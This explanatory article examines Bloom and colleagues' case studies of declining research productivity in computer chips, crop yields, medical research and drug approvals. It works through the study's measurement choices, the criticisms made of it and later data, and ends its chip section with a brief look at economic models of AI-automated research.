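# Nicholas Bloom's case studies of research productivity: Moore's law, crop yields and medicine

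## How the studies measure research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* is a study of technological progress by four economists, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. The *American Economic Review* published it in April 2020, after a 2017 working paper. The economists examined how much research each year's improvement required in technologies with long records of progress, including computer chips, farm crops and medical treatments. In almost every case, the same rate of progress now takes far more research than it used to. In the best-known case, doubling the density of a computer chip takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

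Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, writes in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that the paper is widely known for this striking pattern, although its stated purpose was narrower. Bloom and his co-authors wanted to test the assumption, which many economists build into their models of long-run growth, that a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology or a whole economy growing at a constant percentage rate indefinitely.

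### The identity and the hypothesis

The calculation rests on one line of arithmetic:

*growth rate of the technology = research productivity × number of researchers*

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Suppose 100 researchers in a battery industry raise the energy a battery can store by 5 percent a year. Each researcher accounts for 0.05 percentage points of growth. Twenty years later, storage still grows by 5 percent a year, but the industry now needs 400 researchers, so each accounts for only 0.0125 points. Research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its old level. That is a decline of about 7 percent a year, with a half-life (the time it takes to halve) of ten years.

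The equation is true by definition, because it defines research productivity as growth divided by the number of researchers. The hypothesis that this ratio stays constant over time could be false. If it were true, the battery industry's 400 researchers should have produced growth of 20 percent a year. In the working-paper version of the study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) explain why the hypothesis matters for policy. If research productivity is constant, a subsidy that permanently enlarges the research workforce permanently raises the growth rate. If research productivity falls, the workforce has to keep expanding to maintain the same growth rate.

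Because the studies define research productivity as a leftover, it reflects everything else that affects the growth rate. A run of bad harvests, or a regulation that keeps a good invention off the market, lowers measured research productivity even if researchers are as inventive as ever.

### Why the authors divide spending by pay

Bloom and colleagues calculate an effective number of researchers from research spending, because spending records go back further than reliable counts of researchers and are easier to match to a particular technology. They divide each year's spending by that year's average earnings for highly educated workers (in their US data, men with four or more years of college). This gives the number of people the money could have hired if all of it had gone on salaries.

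This can look odd, because research budgets also pay for microscopes and computers, and budgets from different decades are usually compared by correcting them for prices. Clancy gives an example in an OECD essay, also called *Are ideas getting harder to find?*. In it, a scientist's salary, after inflation, is $20,000 in 1950 and $80,000 in 2000, and an industry's research spending rises from $20 million to $80 million. Dividing spending by salary gives 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half the money goes on salaries, the industry employs 500 actual scientists in each year, but its equipment budget grows from $10 million to $40 million. Correcting only for prices would make the research effort appear to have quadrupled.

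Growth theory gives a reason to prefer the first answer. Write A for the level of technology and R for the goods and services spent on research, and suppose that each year's addition to technology is proportional to that spending:

*addition to A = α × R*

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

*growth rate of A = α × (R / A)*

In a growing economy wages rise roughly in step with technology, so R / A moves with spending divided by pay. Under the hypothesis, steady growth therefore requires only that research spending keep up with wages. Dividing by prices would have shown falling research productivity even in an imaginary economy that obeyed the hypothesis. Because pay has risen faster than prices, dividing by pay also makes research effort grow more slowly, and the measured decline smaller, than dividing by prices would.

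Bloom and colleagues think that dividing research spending by pay also adjusts for differences in talent, at least in part. An industry that expands its research staff eighteenfold will presumably have to hire some less able people, who should earn less. A recruit who is half as able and earns half the salary adds half as much to spending, and so counts as half a researcher.

As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented. If so, average graduate pay understates how fast the price of a given level of talent has risen, and dividing research spending by it yields too many effective researchers and exaggerates the fall in productivity. In their online appendix of September 2019, Bloom and his co-authors recalculated their results with two other divisors. When they added a percentage point a year to the growth of graduate pay, research productivity for Moore's law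 (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) fell by 5.8 percent a year instead of 6.8. When they divided by national income per person, which the theory above also permits, it fell by 5.6 percent a year. Of the eighteen series they recalculated, only one, a version of the cotton series, showed rising productivity under either divisor.

Research effort also trends upward when it is measured by the number of researchers instead of spending. In the appendix, a count of full-time-equivalent researchers in the United States follows nearly the same path as the national spending-based series. Ekerdt and Wu, economists who are otherwise critical of how people read the paper, made their own count from surveys and censuses and report a consistent trend in a July 2026 supplement.

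### Duplicated work, weaker recruits and scarce equipment

Doubling the number of researchers may not double the flow of discoveries, because two teams can make the same one. Economists allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power, usually written λ, that is smaller than one. With λ at one half, four times as many researchers do only twice as much useful work. Bloom and colleagues set λ to one in their main results. If growth is steady and research effort is rising, a lower λ makes the decline in research productivity smaller, but productivity still falls for any λ above zero. For Moore's law, a λ of one half, which is a severe allowance for duplication, would cut the annual fall from 6.8 percent to about 3.4 percent.

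Part of the measured decline may reflect a fall in researchers' average ability. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate from earnings data that the average ability of US researchers fell by about 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, mainly because college education expanded. They argue that this part of the productivity decline will stop once research no longer takes a growing share of the workforce. Accounting for this nearly doubles the long-run growth rate that the standard models predict, but it explains only a small part of the historical decline for chips. Spread over 57 years, a 49 percent loss is about 1.2 percent a year, not much more than the one-point allowance in the appendix, so most of the 6.8 percent annual fall remains.

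Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, object instead that people and equipment are poor substitutes for each other. When they treat laboratories and computers as a separate input, they find a shortage of equipment for a fast-growing research workforce, but no downward trend in US research productivity between 1968 and 2019. If they are right, a given rate of progress still costs more than it used to, but more investment in equipment could bring the cost down again.

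### Why the authors studied single technologies

Bloom and colleagues calculate that research productivity across the US economy has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s. But several growth theorists explained in the late 1990s why a figure for the whole economy cannot establish whether ideas are getting harder to find.

Research productivity can appear to fall across an economy even when the constant-productivity hypothesis holds exactly within each product. For example, an economy might have ten products with ten researchers working on each, and a generation later have a hundred products, again with ten researchers on each. National research effort has risen tenfold, but the national growth rate may not have changed, because each product gets as much research as before and improves as fast as before. The only way to tell this situation from a real decline is to compare the improvement of a single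 product, or something close to one, with the research aimed at it.

That comparison requires two long, matching data series, which largely determined which cases went into the paper. Bloom and his coauthors also looked at lighting, solar panels and genome sequencing. They dropped all three because, although each has a good record of improvement, they could not build a research series to compare with it.

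Bloom and his co-authors chose cases for which data were available. This is much better than choosing cases by their results, but it does not produce a random sample. Industries with forty years of orderly spending records tend to be large and old, so one would expect the easy improvements to have been made already. Solar panels and genome sequencing have both improved extremely fast, and the study does not establish whether research on them became less productive. In the working paper, Bloom and his co-authors acknowledge that their cases may not be representative, and they use company accounts to get a wider sample.

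### Percentage gains or absolute gains

Everything so far assumes that progress comes in percentages. Bloom and colleagues define an "idea" so that a steady flow of ideas produces steady percentage growth. Each idea therefore raises income by some fraction of a percent, though they could equally have defined it as raising income by a certain number of dollars. Many readers outside growth economics find this choice strange. In a post titled *Should-Read*, the research organisation Equitable Growth accepts that progress gets harder under this definition, then asks, "But why should that be the benchmark?"

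Clancy uses corn to show how much the result depends on whether we measure progress in bushels or percentages. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant, while the average corn yield rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 bushels to about 150. That annual gain is 1.5 percent growth at 100 bushels but only 1.0 percent at 150. From the same data, someone who counts bushels would conclude that constant research produced constant progress and that ideas are no harder to find, while someone who counts percentages would conclude that research productivity fell by a third.

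Measuring research productivity by absolute gains would make research look ever more productive in almost any technology that improves exponentially, however many people it takes to sustain the growth. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, both the total and the number added each year grow about three-million-fold over 43 years. Research effort on chips rose eighteenfold, so the number of transistors added per researcher rose more than 150,000-fold.

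Absolute gains also depend on which quantity is measured. Engineers fit more transistors onto a chip by making its features narrower. Going from 10,000 nanometres to 5,000 is a gain of 5,000, and going from 100 to 50 is a gain of 50, though both steps multiply density by four. Chip research has therefore become drastically less productive if the measure is nanometres removed, but drastically more productive if it is transistors added. Percentage rates avoid this problem because the growth rate of density is a constant multiple of the rate at which width shrinks. This seems a better reason to use percentages than convention.

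The choice of output measure can also reverse a result in national data. Growiec and colleagues measured research output by US patent applications and found that applications per effective researcher rose by about 0.7 percent a year between 1968 and 2019. When they divided applications by the stock of patents already in force, which turns the count into something like a growth rate, output per effective researcher fell by about 1.6 percent a year.

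Bloom and colleagues concede that their definition of an idea is a convenient one, and that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. They defend the question as relevant because the models they test make predictions in percentages, and people judge rising living standards in percentages too, so it matters if a given percentage gain takes more research every decade. This defence justifies their measure as a test of those models, but it gives much less support to the everyday reading of the published title, that scientists are running out of things to discover. As Clancy notes in the OECD essay, nobody in this literature has counted ideas directly.

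This argument mostly doesn't apply to the studies of individual diseases, which measure output in years of life saved, an absolute quantity, and divide it by the number of scientific publications.

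## Moore's law: eighteen times the research effort for the same growth

Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, is named after Gordon Moore, who predicted in 1965 that electronic circuits would keep getting smaller and cheaper. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen faster in the semiconductor industry than in the economy as a whole, although they had thought such a fast-growing industry would be a natural place to find it constant.

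### The calculation

The economists assumed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years throughout, rather than estimating progress year by year. They based this on a Wikipedia chart of transistor counts since 1971, on which the points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Doubling every two years is growth of 35 percent a year compounded continuously, or 41 percent compounded annually. They usually call this growth in chip density, which is a little loose because a processor can also hold more transistors by being bigger. In response to claims that Moore's law was slowing, they argued that any slowdown would only strengthen their result, since research effort would then have produced even less growth.

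All the change in the result therefore comes from research effort. Bloom and colleagues collected the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms around the world and 11 makers of chip-factory equipment. They counted all the research spending of specialists such as Intel and National Semiconductor. Conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba also did research in many other fields, so the economists multiplied each conglomerate's budget by the share of its US patents in the semiconductor class. They then divided the combined spending by graduate pay to get the effective number of researchers.

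Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Growth in transistor counts is assumed to have stayed at 35 percent a year, so growth per researcher fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level. This is a decline of 6.8 percent a year, or a halving about every ten years. If researchers had remained as productive as in 1971, the research effort of 2014 would have produced growth of 630 percent a year (18 × 35), and transistor counts would have doubled about every 40 days. A moderate allowance for duplicated work (λ = 3/4) reduces the annual decline to 5.1 percent.

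The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, not the number of people employed. If salaries had shrunk from half of research budgets to a quarter, the industry would have employed only nine times as many people. The article's abstract refers to "the number of researchers required", which makes the 18 easy to mistake for a headcount, and many readers have done so. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) said that Moore's law now takes "18 times as many scientists" as in the 1970s. It also concluded that each researcher now generates an eighteenth of the economic value. That doesn't follow either, because the study measures percentage growth in transistor counts, and a 1 percent improvement was worth far more to the economy in 2014 than in 1971.

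### How much the answer depends on which research counts

No accounting rule separates research on fitting more transistors onto a chip from the rest of a chip company's research, so Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation in several ways. In the "narrow" versions, they applied the patent weights to every firm, including Intel. In the "broad" versions, described above, they counted specialists' research in full. In some versions they also halved the weight of conglomerates and newer firms that concentrate on memory chips or on chips for cars and televisions.

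| Research counted | Rise in effort, and fall in productivity | Annual fall in productivity | Half-life (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 10.3 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 14.5 |
| Narrow, with half weights | 11-fold | 5.6% | 12.3 |
| Broad, with half weights | 26-fold | 7.6% | 9.1 |
| Intel only (narrow) | 347-fold | 13.6% | 5.1 |
| Intel and AMD (narrow) | 352-fold | 13.6% | 5.1 |

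The half weights make the decline look steeper because they remove a larger share of the research done in 1971 than of the research done in 2014. The two bottom rows are weak evidence of how hard chips are to make. Intel was three years old in 1971 and did 0.4 percent of the industry's research, so its 347-fold increase mostly reflects its growth from a start-up into a very large company.

All of these versions assume steady 35 percent growth. To avoid this assumption, the economists also measured output as growth in the semiconductor industry's total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour, capital and other inputs. As they explain in the online appendix, they took the TFP figures from a database of US manufacturing industries, smoothed them, and compared them with research spending five years earlier. On this measure, research productivity fell by a factor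 of 5 to 13, depending on which research they counted.

Bloom and colleagues calculated the result both with and without research by equipment makers, because it was unclear whether that research should count. Official statistics put equipment makers in a separate industry, which is a reason to leave their research out. But if a new machine is worth more to a chip factory than its price, part of the equipment maker's achievement appears as productivity growth in the factory.

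### Why the first draft had 75

In a January 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues reported that doubling chip density took more than 75 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Their baseline estimate was a factor of 78, with research productivity falling by 10.1 percent a year. By September they had revised the factor from 78 to 18. Their assumption about transistor counts had not changed, so the whole revision came from the research data.

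The January figures came from company accounts that the economists had assembled with Unni Pillai, a specialist on the semiconductor industry. They included rough shares of the research at two diversified firms, 21 percent at Motorola and half at Texas Instruments. They left out AT&T, IBM, RCA, Philips, Siemens, Toshiba and several other conglomerates entirely, because nobody had yet worked out how much of their research concerned semiconductors. This gap was serious because such companies did much of the early work on chips. Pillai had warned that a similar, slightly broader measure might overstate the growth of research a little for this reason. The economists noted alongside their results that they were preparing patent data to fill the gap, and they used those data in the September version.

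Intel accounted for 2.7 percent of the 1971 total in the January draft and 0.4 percent in the September version, which suggests how much research the draft had missed. If both versions counted Intel's spending in the same way, the estimate of the industry's research in 1971 grew nearly sevenfold. The estimate for 2014 must then have grown by only about half, since the ratio of 2014 research to 1971 research fell from 78 to 18.

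This history is a reason for caution about the table above. The industry-wide alternatives in the January draft's table ranged from 25-fold to 89-fold, yet the new headline figure eight months later fell outside that range. The present range of 8 to 26 likewise shows how much the answer depends on the weights, but not how much early research the records still miss. Company accounts leave out university and government laboratories, for example, and if these did a larger share of chip research in 1971 than in 2014, the true increase was smaller than 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge the risk of this kind of error and say they took care to include firms that are no longer household names, such as Fairchild. But an error large enough to erase the decline is hard to imagine, because the missing research would have to be 17 times everything recorded for 1971, with nothing missing in 2014.

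### Spillovers, patent weights and Intel's troubles

Chip designers also benefit from discoveries in other fields, such as materials science. Bloom and colleagues argue that this help can't produce a decline in measured research productivity, because it raises productivity by improving chips without the industry paying for the research. That holds only if the help did not shrink over time. If chipmakers relied heavily on outside physics and chemistry in the 1970s and later had to do more of that work themselves, productivity would appear to fall even if the problems were no harder. In a footnote to the January draft, Bloom and colleagues concede that larger spillovers at the start could distort the result, but say they know of no evidence for them.

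The patent weights are crude, because a patent is not a fixed amount of research. The semiconductor class accounted for 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8 percent in 2010. The weights therefore imply that Intel had almost stopped researching semiconductors by the time it was one of the world's largest chipmakers. Many of its later patents presumably covered circuit design, software and whole computer systems, and only some of that work helped make use of the extra transistors. The narrow measure therefore probably counts too little of Intel's later research, and the broad measure too much. Intel's research effort rose 1,265-fold in the unweighted January data and 347-fold with the weights. Research productivity still falls 8-fold on the narrow measure, so the weights mainly affect how large the decline is, not whether there is one.

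José Luis Ricón raised a different objection on his blog, Nintil, in late 2020. He noticed in the study's data that Intel's research budget was far larger than any other company's in recent years, and suggested that Intel might be getting worse at finding ideas, rather than ideas getting harder to find. Between 1996 and 2015, Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold, while that of its rival AMD rose 2.4-fold. Yet on a common speed test, AMD's processors became six times as fast between 2016 and 2020, while Intel's became 1.5 times as fast.

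The comparison is weaker evidence against the study than it looks. AMD was catching up from far behind, as Ricón acknowledges, and it had handed its manufacturing to the Taiwanese company TSMC, so its own budget leaves out much of the research behind its chips. A bigger problem is that the speed comparison begins in 2016, two years after the study's data end, so Intel's troubles in those years can't explain the earlier decline that the study found.

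Ricón then tested his own idea by excluding Intel and counting only TSMC and the equipment makers, on the grounds that they work on fitting in more transistors, not on designing processors. Their combined spending rose about 15.6-fold between 1995 and 2015, while pay rose 1.9-fold, so the effective number of researchers rose 8.11-fold. He concluded that the result reported by Bloom and his co-authors stands.

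Ricón observes that his figure of 8.11 is close to the study's narrow estimate, but his covers only 20 years and the narrow estimate covers 43. His figure implies that research effort grew about 10.5 percent a year, compared with 4.8 percent for the narrow measure and 6.8 percent for the baseline, so the decline looks steeper without Intel. Some of this is probably the start-up effect again, since TSMC was only eight years old in 1995 and later took over manufacturing that other companies had done themselves. The recalculation is good evidence that the decline doesn't depend on Intel, but weaker evidence about its speed.

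### Steep decline, mild diminishing returns

Research productivity has fallen faster in chips than in the US economy as a whole, by 6.8 percent a year against about 5 percent, yet few technologies have ever improved as quickly as chips. It seems odd that companies would spend heavily on research in a field where its productivity was falling so fast.

Bloom and colleagues resolve this by separating the decline per year from the decline per improvement. They suppose that research productivity depends on how advanced the technology already is:

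*research productivity = α × A^(−β)*

Here A is the level of the technology and α is a constant. The diminishing-returns parameter, β, is the percentage by which research productivity falls for each 1 percent improvement in the technology. If β is zero, research productivity is constant. The economists estimate β by dividing the annual fall in research productivity by the annual growth of the technology. For chips, β is 7 / 35, or 0.2. For the US economy, where TFP grows by about 1.5 percent a year and research productivity falls by about 5 percent, β is more than 3.

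With a β of 0.2, each doubling of the transistor count lowers research productivity by only 13 percent, whereas a β of 3 would cut it to an eighth. Chip research has lost so much productivity because the transistor count doubled more than 21 times in 43 years. The whole economy's TFP, growing at 1.5 percent a year, takes about 46 years to double once.

The industry could move so far along the curve because its research effort grew so fast. In this model, steady growth requires

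*growth rate of the technology = growth rate of research effort / β*

so research effort growing at 7 percent a year sustains growth of 35 percent in chips, but would sustain only a little over 2 percent in a technology with a β of 3. Bloom and colleagues think the effort grew so much because so many other industries use computers. Demand for better chips rose fast enough to make the research worth paying for even as each researcher achieved less.

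Chips have the lowest positive β of all the cases. Estimates range from 4.5 to 7.2 for corn and from 3.7 to 6.8 for wheat, depending on which research is included. For the sales of listed companies, β is about 1.1.

These comparisons need some care, because β depends on the measure of progress. The width of a chip's features improves at half the rate of density, so measuring progress by width gives a β of 7 / 17.5, or 0.4, from the same history. Comparing a count of transistors with a whole economy's TFP is therefore not quite fair, but the online appendix has TFP for both the semiconductor industry and the economy. When the economists assumed that graduate pay rose a percentage point faster each year, β was 0.3 for the industry and 2.5 for the economy, a narrower gap but still about eightfold.

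### Chips since 2014

The study's chip data end in 2014. Many engineers and economists have since argued that Moore's law is slowing as transistors approach physical limits. Research productivity would fall further if progress slowed, or if research budgets kept growing while the pace of progress stayed the same. For productivity to rise, the growth rate of transistor counts would have to increase by a larger percentage than research effort.

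In 2020, Ricón found that transistor counts still seemed to be rising exponentially, while other measures of chip progress had slowed. The fall in the cost of making a transistor may also have slowed. *Measuring Moore's Law*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, puts the average fall at 20 to 30 percent a year, but adds "as long as it continued". If it did slow, a study that measured output by cost would find a steeper recent decline in research productivity than one that used transistor counts.

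Newer data on graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, give a similar value for β. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an estimate that Tom Davidson made in 2023 from data for 2006 to 2022. He found that each 1 percent increase in research effort went with a hardware improvement of about 5.2 percent, with a range from 4.3 to 7.1. The corresponding figure from Bloom and colleagues is 35 / 7, or 5. On this evidence, research productivity was still falling as chips improved, and by about as much for each improvement as before. Half of Davidson's period overlaps with the original study, so his estimate only partly tests the years since 2014.

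*GATE* also shows how much β depends on the allowance for duplicated work. It assumes a central value of 0.4 for λ, so the same evidence gives a β of about 0.08 (0.4 / 5.2). The data determine the ratio of λ to β fairly well, but not either number separately.

Economists now use these estimates to forecast what happens if AI does the research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) models an economy in which AI improves the chips and software it runs on. In a column on the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to ever-accelerating growth as automating a task in ordinary production, because diminishing returns are so mild in hardware. The calculation assumes that tasks only humans can do never slow down the rest, but the economists expect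 such bottlenecks to matter.

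## Crop yields and medical research

Crops are easier to compare across decades than most products because a bushel of corn today is much like one from fifty years ago. Bloom and colleagues measured progress in corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat by the average US yield per planted acre, which roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. They smoothed the yields, since one drought can ruin a year's harvest, and compared each year's research with the growth in yields over the next five years.

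The research figures required more guesswork. Data on private spending on seed research covered all crops together, so the economists divided the total using crop shares, which were available for only eight years between 1960 and 2001, and filled the gaps by linear interpolation. They had no crop shares for research on crop protection, such as pesticides, so they used the average of three indirect indicators. For public research, they joined two series, one of which was about 40 percent lower than the other in the year they overlapped. The overall upward trend in research is therefore more reliable than the figure for any single crop.

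They made each calculation twice, once counting only research on better seeds and once adding research on crop protection and maintenance. The table gives the change in research productivity from 1969 to 2009, with the annual rate in brackets.

| Crop | Seed research only | Crop protection included |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 52-fold fall (9.9%) | 12-fold fall (6.2%) |
| Soybeans | 19-fold fall (7.3%) | 6-fold fall (4.4%) |
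| Cotton | 4-fold fall (3.4%) | 1.7-fold rise (1.3%) |
| Wheat | 12-fold fall (6.1%) | 4-fold fall (3.3%) |

Research on corn seed rose 23-fold, so research productivity would have fallen 23-fold if corn yields had kept growing at their 1969 rate. It fell 52-fold because yield growth dropped to 44 percent (23/52) of that rate. Under the broader measure of research, productivity fell 12-fold. Yield growth is the same under both measures, so the broader measure of research rose only about fivefold (12 × 0.44). Companies were already spending heavily on pesticide research in 1969, when private seed research was small.

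Cotton is the exception, because its yield growth increased by more than its research effort did when crop protection is included. Clancy also points to long periods when research on cotton and wheat stayed roughly constant while yields grew at a steady rate.

Average yields can also change because farmers plant on better or worse land. Bloom and colleagues checked whether changes in land quality could explain their results, and they looked at individual states as well as the national average. Both checks still showed a decline in research productivity.

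A harder problem is that much crop research has aims other than yield. Genetically modified corn that tolerates a weedkiller saves farmers labour and money without necessarily producing more bushels. Clancy, in *Is technological progress in US agriculture slowing?*, cites an estimate that farmers will pay an extra $5 to $17 per acre for one such trait. But Clancy calculates that the share of research aimed at yield would have had to fall by 83 to 95 percent to explain the whole decline in corn research productivity. Some shift away from yield research seems likely, but not one that large.

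TFP for the whole of US agriculture counts savings on labour, pesticides and machinery as progress, which yields miss. On this measure, research productivity fell 3.9-fold between 1970 and 2007, or 3.7 percent a year. Using worldwide agricultural research instead of US research gives a steeper fall of about 5.5 percent a year from 1980 to 2010. These figures are better evidence than the 52-fold fall for corn because they also avoid the uncertain division of spending among crops.

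### Research that only keeps yields from falling

In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, the agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022) give the most detailed criticism of the crop results. They accept that research has grown enormously while productivity growth has slowed, but deny that this shows researchers have become less productive. They argue that Bloom and colleagues treat research as if its benefits began almost at once and lasted forever, and that neither is true in farming.

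A new wheat variety takes years to breed and more years for farmers to adopt. It later loses its value because pests and diseases evolve to overcome its defences, the climate changes or a better variety replaces it. Some research therefore only keeps yields where they are. Agricultural economists call this maintenance research.

They usually describe the process with a stock of useful knowledge, which research adds to and wear reduces. In its simplest form:

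*this year's knowledge = last year's knowledge × (1 − δ) + this year's research*

Here δ is the share of knowledge that becomes useless each year. If research adds 10 units a year and δ is 10 percent, a stock of 50 units loses 5 and gains 10, so it grows by 10 percent. Once the stock reaches 100 units, it loses 10 a year and growth stops. Researchers still add 10 units a year, but those units only replace knowledge that has become useless. Research productivity, measured as growth divided by the number of researchers, would fall to zero.

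In this model, lasting growth requires research to keep growing. Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025), in *R&D lags in economic models*, tested several versions on long-run US farm data and preferred one in which research affects productivity over 50 years. They estimate that a 1 percent larger stock of knowledge raises farm productivity by 0.21 percent. If research grows by 5 percent a year, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, and productivity grows by about 1 percent a year. Productivity growth is then steady while research effort rises, so research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it falls by about 5 percent a year, even though the researchers themselves have not changed.

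This is a good argument against blaming researchers, but Bloom and colleagues were testing whether constant research can sustain constant percentage growth. It can't if constant research leads to zero growth. Alston and Pardey recognise this, and write that they would object much less to a paper that only asked whether exponential growth was getting harder to achieve.

Their preferred model also has steep diminishing returns. With an estimate of 0.21, and everything else unchanged, doubling farm productivity through research takes about 27 times as much knowledge. Many people would describe that as progress getting harder, whatever the cause.

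If research grows at a steady rate, the long delay does not change the annual decline, because comparing yields with research from twenty years earlier lowers the research figure at both ends of the period by the same proportion. A delay would distort the result if research had recently surged and the benefits were still to come. There is little sign of this for corn so far. Clancy finds that the steady rise in bushels per acre continued until 2021, and he estimates that farm research has its peak effect after around 20 years. Research from before 2000 should therefore have had much of its effect by 2021.

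For agriculture as a whole, the delay may explain some of the timing of the slowdown in productivity growth. US agricultural research stagnated from about 1980, and TFP growth in the US Department of Agriculture's data slowed about 20 years later. But in rival data compiled by a group that includes Alston and Pardey, the slowdown began in the 1990s, which Clancy considers too early for the stagnation in research to explain it fully.

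### The evidence from wheat

Alston and Pardey also counted the wheat varieties that US farmers grew and found about 20 to 30 new ones a year between 1985 and 2004, rising to about 70 a year by the mid-2010s. The number of scientists breeding wheat stayed at around 200 from 1970 onwards, so each scientist was producing more new varieties. Farmers were also replacing old varieties faster, and the average age of the wheat varieties in their fields fell from 16 years in 1960 to 9.3 in 2019.

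This contradicts the article's figures, in which research effort on wheat seed rose 6.1-fold between 1969 and 2009. Part of the gap comes from private companies, because neither team had direct annual records of their wheat breeding. Alston and Pardey estimated private wheat research from wheat's share of the value of farm output, and assumed that a private scientist cost as much as a public one. Bloom and colleagues used interpolated crop shares.

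Even if Alston and Pardey are right about the number of breeders, research productivity measured by yield still fell. In the article's data, effort rose 6.1-fold and productivity fell 12-fold, so the growth rate of wheat yields roughly halved. With constant effort, research productivity would also have roughly halved, a much smaller decline than 12-fold.

Wheat yields rose in a straight line while the number of new varieties surged, so the average new variety added less to yields than before. More of the new varieties may have been replacing defences that pests had overcome, or breeders may have been making smaller improvements. A count of varieties cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it does not show how useful each variety was.

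Finally, Alston and Pardey point to a review of 492 studies, which found that the financial returns to agricultural research are "as high as ever". High returns are a good reason to keep funding the research, but they are compatible with the decline that Bloom and colleagues report, because a 1 percent gain in yield is worth more when the harvest is larger.

In *Slow Magic*, Alston, Pardey and colleagues (2023) repeated the argument about delays for a wider audience of economists. Bloom and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

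### Years of life saved

Medicine has no equivalent of the bushel, so Bloom and colleagues measured its progress in years of life saved. For each disease, they multiplied three numbers:

*years of life saved = share of deaths from the disease × years lost per death × percentage fall in mortality*

Suppose that a disease causes a quarter of all deaths, that each victim loses 12 years of life on average, and that mortality from the disease falls by 2 percent in a year. The gain is 0.25 × 12 × 0.02 = 0.06 years of life per person, or about 22 days. For a population of 100,000, the total is 6,000 years.

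The economists divided the years of life saved by the number of publications on each disease in PubMed, a database of medical literature, and separately by the number of clinical trials. They did not use spending because it is hard to say which disease a medical research budget is for. If 10,000 publications on the disease in the example appear that year, each accounts for 0.6 years of life saved.

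| Disease | Period | Fall by publications | Fall by clinical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | 1.2-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 8.2-fold | 22.6-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5.3-fold | 25.3-fold |

Both columns use the same years of life saved, so the falls in research productivity differ only because clinical trials multiplied faster than publications. For all cancers, the growth factor for trials was four times that for publications (4.8 / 1.2).

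Measured by publications, research productivity for all cancers rose until the mid-1980s and then fell by more, leaving a net 1.2-fold decline. Someone who measured only the first decade would have concluded that ideas about cancer were getting easier to find. The net figure is weak evidence of a long decline, and the trials and the years after the mid-1980s provide stronger evidence.

### What publications and survival rates can show

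Publications are an odd measure of research effort, since they are also one of its products. If scientists had started splitting the same work into more papers, effort would appear to rise and productivity would appear to fall. In his review for the OECD, Clancy reports that the number of papers per author changed very little during the twentieth century and has risen slightly since. Counting papers is therefore a reasonable way to track the number of researchers, at least until about 2000. Paper counts are a poor measure of cost, because a paper on a small laboratory experiment counts as much as one on a trial with thousands of patients.

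The measure of progress against cancer has a different weakness, since earlier diagnosis can improve it without helping anyone. Bloom and colleagues computed mortality from five-year survival, the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. A woman who finds a lump at 63 and dies of breast cancer at 67 has lived four years after diagnosis. If a scan had found the tumour at 60 and she had still died at 67, she would have lived seven years after diagnosis and counted as a five-year survivor. Screening also raises the survival rate by finding some tumours that would never have killed the patient.

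Breast cancer screening spread through the United States mainly in the 1980s and 1990s, so it probably inflated the measured gains in the middle of the period more than at either end. That could distort the curve and make the fall from the peak look too steep. Screening is less likely to explain an 8.2-fold fall between 1975 and 2006, unless it was already raising survival quickly in the 1970s. Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women would be a safer measure, because the date of diagnosis does not affect it.

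For heart disease, the economists used the death rate among people aged 55 to 64, which avoids this problem. But deaths from heart disease also fall when people stop smoking, eat better or reach a hospital sooner. Research contributed to some of these changes, since scientists showed that smoking was dangerous, but the benefits took decades to arrive and also depended on taxes and habits. A deliberately severe correction would assume that such causes produced half of the gains around 1968 and none of those around 2011. Research productivity would still have fallen about 2.7-fold, instead of 5.3-fold.

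Under this formula, past success can also lower measured research productivity. When doctors prevent many deaths from heart disease, its share of all deaths shrinks, and the next 2 percent fall in mortality saves fewer years of life. In the example above, if the disease caused an eighth of all deaths instead of a quarter, the same percentage improvement would save 3,000 years instead of 6,000. The benefit to patients is smaller, so this is not an error. But part of the measured decline may reflect the success of earlier research rather than the difficulty of finding the next treatment.

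### New drugs since 1970

Bloom and colleagues also counted new drugs, defined as active ingredients that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved for the first time. They took research spending from an annual survey by PhRMA, the trade association of large US drug companies, and divided it by graduate pay, as in their other case studies.

Drug approvals showed little trend between 1970 and the early 2010s, while research effort rose ninefold. Research productivity fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered to a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014. The drug industry calls the long decline "Eroom's law", which is Moore's law spelled backwards. Scannell helped coin the term in 2012 to draw attention to the contrast with computer chips.

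The recovery continued for a while. FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) lists an average of about 47 approvals a year from 2016 to 2025. The agency's average since 2007 is 38, which implies about 29 a year from 2007 to 2015. In PhRMA's survey figures (2022), average spending rose from about $51 billion a year in 2007–2015 to $82 billion in 2016–2021. Approvals and spending both grew by about 60 percent. Because pay also rose, the effective number of researchers grew more slowly than spending, so approvals per effective researcher must have increased.

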